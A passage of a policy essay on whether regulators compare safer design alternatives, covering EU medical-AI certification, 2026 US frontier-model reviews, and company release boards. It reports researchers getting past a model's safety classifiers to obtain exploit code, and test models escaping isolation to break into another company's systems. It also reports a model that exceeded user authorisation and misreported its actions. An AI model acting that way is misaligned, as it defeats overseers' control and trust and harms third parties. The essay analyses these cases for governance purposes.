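| Scan software that needs device certification | A notified body, as part of the device assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Hiring, credit scoring and most other listed uses | The provider itself | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems on the list | The provider, if it has fully applied recognised standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |

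A company with a lending model like Upstart's would therefore decide for itself whether it had reduced risk as far as technically feasible. For scan software, the certifier can obtain the training and test data if its work requires them, demand further tests and, as a last resort, examine the trained model. Relman Colfax had similar access to Upstart's data, but a certifier can also withhold the certificate.

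An amendment of July 2026, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, set the dates in the table. The original dates were August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. They were delayed partly because the technical standards were not ready. Systems already on the market on the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, so a company has some incentive to release a product early and change it little. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed removing medical devices from the group of products these requirements apply to directly. Lawmakers would then have to add any AI requirements they wanted to keep to the device rules.

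### Whether a certifier could refuse because a safer design exists

Suppose the company whose product misses 11 bleeds applies for a European certificate, and the certifier knows of the product that misses four. The EU's Court of Justice does not appear to have decided whether the certifier could refuse the certificate for that reason.

The argument for refusal is based on the text of the law. A competing product on the market proves that a lower risk is technically feasible, so a company whose product misses nearly three times as many bleeds has arguably not reduced its risk as far as possible. The company must show that its product meets the requirements, and a certifier must refuse a product that does not. The state of the art also changes, so 11 misses may have been acceptable when every product missed 12, but not once most products miss four.

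The company would answer that the duty concerns its own product. Article 9 refers to the design of the system under assessment, not to the best system anyone has built. The company may be unable to copy its rival's four-miss product, which may depend on a million scans that only the rival holds. ISO 14971 also describes the state of the art as generally accepted good practice, which is not necessarily the most advanced technology. And EU lawmakers wrote an express test of alternatives for dangerous chemicals and for devices that hospitals make themselves, but did not include one in the general requirements of the Medical Device Regulation or in Article 9.

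Considering alternative designs would also be difficult in practice. A certifier is not allowed to advise the companies it assesses, so it can object to a design but cannot work out a better one for them. It must also keep a rival's error rates confidential, so if it refused approval based on those rates, it could hardly explain why to the company, which has a right to appeal.

The company has the better argument about the rival's overall performance, unless its own product has fallen well behind accepted practice. Nothing suggests that lawmakers wanted only the safest product to remain on the market. But the company can't use that argument to justify leaving out an established safeguard. If most products check for blurred scans and this one only warns about them, the company could adopt the safer design by adding a check, without changing the product's purpose. The order of preference covers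 this case, and the certifier would have good grounds to withhold the certificate until the company adds the check or shows that the check would do more harm than good.

Technical standards affect how far a certifier can challenge a company's design choices. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has officially recognised for this purpose, is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. If a future standard for scan software required an image check, a certifier could refuse a product without one, with little need to argue about feasibility. If the standard only required the company to identify risks, consider options and record its decision, the certifier would find it harder to object to the decision itself. ISO 14971 is mostly of this second kind, because it lets each manufacturer set its own criteria for acceptable risk. The committees that write the AI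 standards may therefore have more influence over which alternatives count than the certifiers who apply those standards.

A certifier would have a stronger case with the hospital's discharge system than with the product that misses 11 bleeds. Confirmation by a clinician uses the same software, so the supplier could not object that only a rival can build it. The AI Act also requires human oversight in proportion to the risk. The supplier's best reply would again be that the product is meant for hours when no clinician is available. In the United States, the first supplier of unattended discharge software would probably have no predicate and would have to answer questions about alternatives in a De Novo review. If the FDA accepted the design without confirmation, a second supplier could name the first product as its predicate and would not have to discuss confirmation.

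## Frontier model release reviews in 2026

In 2026 the US government began to intervene in the release of frontier models. Between April and July it opposed wider access to one, forced another off the market for almost three weeks and delayed a third. Each time there were other options, such as stronger safeguards, access for fewer users or a later date. The companies explained some of their choices in public, but the government explained hardly any of its own. It then wrote a framework for later reviews and kept it secret. The FDA publishes how it compares new scan software with older products, but critics and customers of frontier model developers have no such rule to consult.

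### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June 2026. It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities", which include finding and exploiting flaws in software. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model".

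The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to select "trusted partners" who receive the model early. The 30 days come before release to these partners. Some news reports incorrectly said they come before release to the public. The order sets no interval between the partner release and the public release, so a developer that gave officials access on 1 March and partners access on 31 March could release the model to everyone on 1 April or wait until the autumn.

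The order does not mention alternative designs. The classified tests measure what a model can do, but not whether another version would do the same work with less danger. Officials and developers do have to consider one alternative, limited access, when they choose which trusted partners get the model first. But the order does not require them to compare limited access with stronger safeguards or a longer delay.

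Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. This limit applies only to that section, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

Under section 5(c), the order creates no right enforceable against the government, so a company or citizen who thinks officials overlooked a safer option cannot sue for breach of the order. US courts expect agencies to respond to serious alternatives raised with them, but that duty comes from the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally allows challenges only to final decisions. Officials' comments during a voluntary review may not count as a final decision.

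The review could still come close to examining design. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that participating developers may face more probing questions about a model's architecture and training data. It also warns that the scheme will have gaps if major developers stay out or 30 days proves too short.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies met their 1 August deadline. Two days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. In September the administration had still given no sign of when it might publish the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results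 of a review, or even reveal that one took place. Conner found that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October.

Outsiders therefore cannot establish whether the framework requires reviewers to consider alternatives. It may include a careful comparison of safeguards, or only a pass mark for the cyber tests. The order does not settle this, because a voluntary framework can include any question that developers agree to answer. Companies that have been through a review may know more, but they have said little. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the review of its Astra model "productive".

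The government could publish a rule on alternatives, such as a requirement to consider limited access before recommending a delay, and keep the rest of the framework classified. There are good reasons to keep the tests secret, since a published hacking test would help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass it. Those reasons do not apply to a rule on alternatives, which would not reveal what the tests contain.

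### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it would not make the model generally available. In testing, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the same skills would help attackers if everyone had access. Anthropic instead gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, these were 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 others.

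Anthropic also considered releasing such a model later, with better safeguards. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quoted at the time, the company said it planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous model first, and to make Mythos-class models widely available once the safeguards worked. Its published account covers full release, limited access and delay, and gives a reason for its choice. Most of the approval bodies in the earlier cases had not done as much before a court intervened.

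Anthropic's executives chose to make this comparison, but the company's own rules did not require it. According to a footnote in the system card, the decision did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic had concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, even though the model could do serious damage in the wrong hands.

Later that month Anthropic proposed adding roughly 70 organisations, which would have brought the total to about 120, but the White House objected. Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model* cites unnamed people who said that officials were worried about security, and that some feared Anthropic wouldn't have enough computing power to serve so many users without hampering the government's own use.

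These reasons call for different remedies. If security was the problem, Anthropic could have vetted the newcomers more strictly or given them a version with more safeguards. If computing power was the problem, it could have capped their use and reserved capacity for the government. Nothing on the public record shows that officials considered either remedy. The second reason was also unrelated to the model's safety. The government was both reviewing the plan and a customer, so it had its own interest in keeping the group small. Refusal also prevented the 70 organisations from using the model to look for flaws in their own systems.

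### The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners and released Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, to the public. Fable 5 was in effect the alternative that Anthropic had postponed in April. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) quotes Anthropic's Dianne Na Penn, who said the company was releasing Fable 5 because it felt "more confident with our safety guardrails".

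The most important safeguard is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each conversation for dangerous requests. When a classifier detects one, it blocks Fable's answer, and a weaker model usually replies instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that harmful ones are less likely to get through.

Three days after the release, the government sent Anthropic an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

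The government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic later learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic defended Fable by comparing it with other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when Anthropic repeated the test, three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. All eight other models that Anthropic tried on the exploit, including its small Haiku model, could reproduce it. If that is right, withdrawing Fable gave the public very little protection against this technique, because an attacker could use another model.

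The comparison is relevant, but it has two weaknesses. Anthropic ran it and had an obvious interest in the result. Comparing new models with those already on sale can also lower standards over time, as can happen when the FDA clears a chain of medical devices, each by comparison with an older one. Anthropic said that government researchers who tested its safeguards agreed they were extraordinarily strong. That is evidence that the safeguards are strong, but it does not confirm the comparison with other models.

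A design change settled the dispute. Anthropic, working with the government, trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. So a narrower remedy than withdrawal was possible, and it took less than three weeks to build. Officials could have given Anthropic a deadline to build it while the model stayed in use, or asked for stricter blocking in the meantime. The government has not explained publicly why it did neither.

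The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The following invented figures show how a reviewer could weigh the two versions.

| Per million requests | Harmful requests let through | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifiers | 50 | 20,000 |
| With the new classifier | 10 | 60,000 |

The new version blocks 40 more harmful requests and 40,000 more harmless ones, or 1,000 harmless requests for each harmful one. That is worthwhile if answering the 40 could let someone shut down a power grid, but not if any free model would have answered them. A reviewer who asks only whether the safeguards are sufficient never calculates this ratio. Anthropic described the reported technique as routine defensive work. If so, the new classifier added little safety and made customers' work harder, though it got the product back on sale. The government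 may have had evidence that the danger was greater, but without knowing its reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether the review improved the design.

A court might not have been able to ask either, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the usual basis for such directives, exempts them from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on judicial review. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog casts doubt on whether the export regulations applied to this case at all. One difficulty is that in May 2025 the government had rescinded the rule that would have created a control category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

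### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to give everyone access to its next model family, GPT-5.6, on 26 June, but began with a limited preview at the government's request. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the preview was limited to around 20 companies, which the government had approved. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government, which may mean that officials were only informed of who would have access and did not decide it.

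OpenAI complied, but in the same announcement it argued that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from the people who defend computer systems, among others. It accepted the preview as the quickest way to a broad release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites an 8 July Axios report that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

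OpenAI also gave its own safety reason for releasing the model in phases. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful of the three versions, had not crossed the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. In tests on two web browsers, it found flaws and some components of an attack but did not assemble a complete attack by itself. OpenAI acknowledged that such tests cannot capture every way of using a model, and said it phased the release because of that uncertainty. It is hard to tell how much of the delay came from this judgment and how much from the government's request.

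OpenAI could have released Terra and Luna, the cheaper and weaker models in the family, immediately and held back only Sol. It described Terra's performance as competitive with GPT-5.5, a model already on sale. All three models did much better on a test of exploiting software flaws when they had more time to reason, which may have been a good reason to delay them all. But neither OpenAI nor the government explained publicly why the weaker models had to wait.

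| Decision | Options on the public record | Who raised them | Published reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Full release, limited access, later release with safeguards | Anthropic | Anthropic's, in detail |
| More users for Mythos Preview, April | About 50 organisations or about 120 | Anthropic proposed the expansion; the White House objected | Only unnamed people's accounts of the objection |
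| Fable 5, June | Original safeguards, withdrawal, stricter classifier | Anthropic proposed the original safeguards; the government forced the withdrawal; both worked on the classifier | Anthropic's; no detailed reasons from the government |
| GPT-5.6, June | Broad release or limited preview | OpenAI planned the first; the government asked for the second | OpenAI's |

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute, concludes that the scheme is voluntary in name only, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. That inference is reasonable, although OpenAI may also have had other reasons to want good relations with the government. The institute also warns that an administration could approve one company's model and hold back a rival's for political or financial reasons. A duty to publish reasons would offer some protection, because officials would find it harder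 to hide favouritism if they had to explain why a stricter classifier was enough for one company but not for another.

### Company release boards

AI companies still make most decisions about a model's design and release internally. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes three stages: research, use by employees, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review to move to the next stage. At each stage, OpenAI assesses whether the combined protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". Its Safety Advisory Group and board committee may check these assessments.

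That is a threshold review, like the one in OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The 2025 version lets OpenAI relax its requirements, on certain conditions, if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Comparing a model with other products can therefore weaken a company's standard as well as strengthen it.

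OpenAI chooses between protections within each stage. During research, when it is less sure how a model will behave, it relies more on isolating the model from other computers. It decided to train frontier models without live internet access after two models under test escaped their isolated environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. No outside reviewer ordered this design change. The published account includes no requirement that a reviewer set out rejected options or prefer the safest one that works.

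Reviewers use comparisons with older models mostly as evidence about the new one. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short on staying within its instructions and on reporting what it had done. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* adds that the model was less likely than its predecessors to give up when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off, since a model that works harder at a task may also go beyond what the user authorised. The reported reasons concern only the model's own behaviour, but reviewers comparing alternatives could also have asked whether it was safe enough with fewer permissions or with a person confirming its actions.

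Anthropic's current policy, the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, centres on regular risk reports. When the company releases a model that is significantly more capable than those in the last report, it must publish a discussion of how the new model changes the analysis. It therefore compares the new model with the earlier ones, but only to measure how much the risk has changed. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on "safety cases", written arguments that a model's risks are acceptable. If a model reaches a critical capability level, the company makes it generally available only after a governance body finds the safety case adequate. Neither policy requires the company to show that no safer version would have sufficed.

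Outside auditors will soon examine some of these processes. In late 2026 leading developers signed a voluntary agreement with the White House, which the libertarian Cato Institute describes as self-regulation. Each company promises internal controls, a team to run them, an external auditor and an independent board committee. Representatives of six signatories met officials on 3 December. They agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for the controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor will check whether the company has the controls it promised. If those controls don't include comparing designs, even a perfect audit will not show which alternatives the company failed to consider. The Cato Institute also notes that nobody has specified who decides whether controls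 are "robust".

### The European code, California's law and a proposed power to block

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, a developer sets criteria for acceptable risk in advance and goes ahead only if its model meets them. If the model fails, the developer must add safeguards, restrict the model or withhold it. The developer also sends the EU's AI Office a report with its reasons for proceeding. The code lists examples of safeguards, such as filtering training data and giving access to vetted users first, but does not require the developer to compare them.

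The code allows a formal comparison between models, in which a developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with respect to a particular risk. The reference model must have been on the market before the code appeared or have completed the full risk assessment, and the developer must know enough about how the reference model works. The new model must create no materially different danger, score no higher on relevant capability tests, and have no known difference in design that could foreseeably increase the risk. If the new model qualifies, the developer can skip some of the more demanding work, including evaluation by independent evaluators from outside the company.

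If the reference model scores 32 out of 100 on a test of knowledge about biological weapons and the new model scores 30, the new model can qualify. If the developer has a third model that scores 10 and does the same job for customers, the code does not require the developer to release that one instead. The comparison only reduces the work for a model that is no worse than an accepted one. It does limit the gradual decline possible with medical devices, because a higher score on one dangerous capability cannot be offset by a lower score on another.

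OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to show how it follows the code. The framework lists "insights from other deployed models" among the sources for its risk analysis. A reviewer could use such insights to propose a safer design, but they are only one of many sources under the framework.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The framework must explain how the company reviews whether its safeguards are adequate before deployment. The company does not have to discuss alternatives. California can fine a company that breaks these rules, but SB 53 gives it no power to block a release.

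The statute's definition of catastrophic risk does contain a comparison. It excludes information that a model provides if the public can find it in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a general-purpose AI model. A model can therefore be compared with a textbook but not with a rival's model. Anthropic could not have used this exclusion for Fable, because its argument was that other AI models had the same abilities. Leaving out other models is a sensible way to stop each new model from making the next one look harmless, but it would also ignore that withdrawing a single product may achieve little.

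According to news reports in October 2026, Anthropic was promoting a bill that would include a power to block releases. In June, the company had objected to the order against Fable but supported a power to stop "unsafe deployments" through a transparent process based on technical facts. A test of whether a model is "unsafe" would be another threshold, so a legislature that wanted officials to compare alternatives would have to add that requirement. To protect the public, it could forbid officials to approve a model without considering established safeguards that the developer had left out. It could also forbid them to block a model if a less restrictive condition would reduce the risk enough, a rule that would have given Anthropic a strong argument for a new classifier instead of a withdrawal.

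### Systems that predict but do not act

All these reviews start from the model the company has built. Some researchers think the more important choice comes earlier, between AI agents, which pursue goals by taking actions, and systems that only answer questions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a system of the second kind, called "Scientist AI". One part would develop theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. The system would have no goals of its own and would not act in the world.

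The predictor could also supervise an agent. Before the agent ran a command, it would estimate the chance that the command would cause serious harm. If the limit were one in 10,000 and the estimate one in 500, the command would not run.

The argument for making reviewers compare whole architectures is that developers have little reason to propose the safer one, because customers pay for agents. GPT-5.6, for example, has a mode that divides complex work among several agents. A reviewer who only adjusts the safeguards on a submitted model won't learn whether a different kind of system could have met the same need. The break-in at Hugging Face required a model that could act on other computers, so a predictor without that access could not have carried it out.

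The strongest argument against requiring reviewers to consider a design like Scientist AI is that nobody has shown it can match frontier agents at the work people use them for. A reviewer would be comparing a finished product with a research proposal. The safety benefit is also uncertain. A predictor could still explain to a criminal how to exploit a software flaw, which was the main worry about Mythos. A user could also connect it to a simple program that carries out its suggestions, creating something close to an agent.

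Reviewers would struggle to fill these gaps. A small government centre cannot train a new kind of frontier-scale model to find out how well it works. It could ask other developers for evidence, but they guard their architectures and training methods closely. Executive Order 14409 places confidentiality and use restrictions on government access, so officials might be unable to use what they learned from one company's model when reviewing another's. A developer would also argue, as the owner of the Prairie State power station did, that the alternative is a different project.

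These objections are much weaker against using the predictor to supervise an agent. The agent would keep its purpose, as a power station does when its owner adds a scrubber, and a reviewer could run the same tasks with and without the supervisor and count the harmful actions. Release is too late to consider a complete change of architecture, because the developer has already paid for the training. That comparison would make more sense at the research stage, where OpenAI now holds its first safety review and a reviewer could ask why the work needs an agent at all.

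### Whether drug-style approval suits frontier models

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that regulators could simply apply the FDA's model to frontier AI, partly because the product is hard to define. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, shared one underlying model but had different safeguards and users. If the model is the product, Fable is a safer configuration that a reviewer of Mythos should consider. If each version is a separate product, Fable is a competitor, and the reviewer has much less reason to consider it. Anthropic could also replace a classifier overnight without changing the model, whereas a drug company cannot change its pill that quickly.

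Carpenter and Ezell also point out that the harms are deeply uncertain, that risks can spread from one system or user to others, and that many actors develop and deploy a model. Nobody knows the probability of a catastrophic cyberattack under either of two designs, so a reviewer cannot compare them exactly. As with the sabotage risk at Limerick, the reviewer may still be able to tell which design is safer, but will find it hard to decide how many blocked customers the extra safety is worth.

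They do not rule out approval regulation, and suggest that experience with other kinds of AI regulation and better testing methods could overcome some of the problems. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped to draft the administration's AI plan, was more sceptical. In April he argued in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that frontier AI poses too wide a range of risks for one licensing body, and that licensing would concentrate too much power over a basic technology. He also rejected leaving developers entirely alone, and wanted private organisations to do much of the checking of safety claims.

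A duty to compare architectures would make Ball's first problem worse, because the licensing body would have to understand designs as well as risks. It would be far easier to compare ways of releasing the same model, since the developer already has the model and can measure how each set of safeguards performs. Reviewers would therefore not need a rival's secrets. For Fable, reviewers could have asked which harmful and harmless requests each classifier blocked, how long a stricter one would take to build, and what damage could occur in the meantime. Officials could keep details of the attack classified and still publish which release options they had considered.
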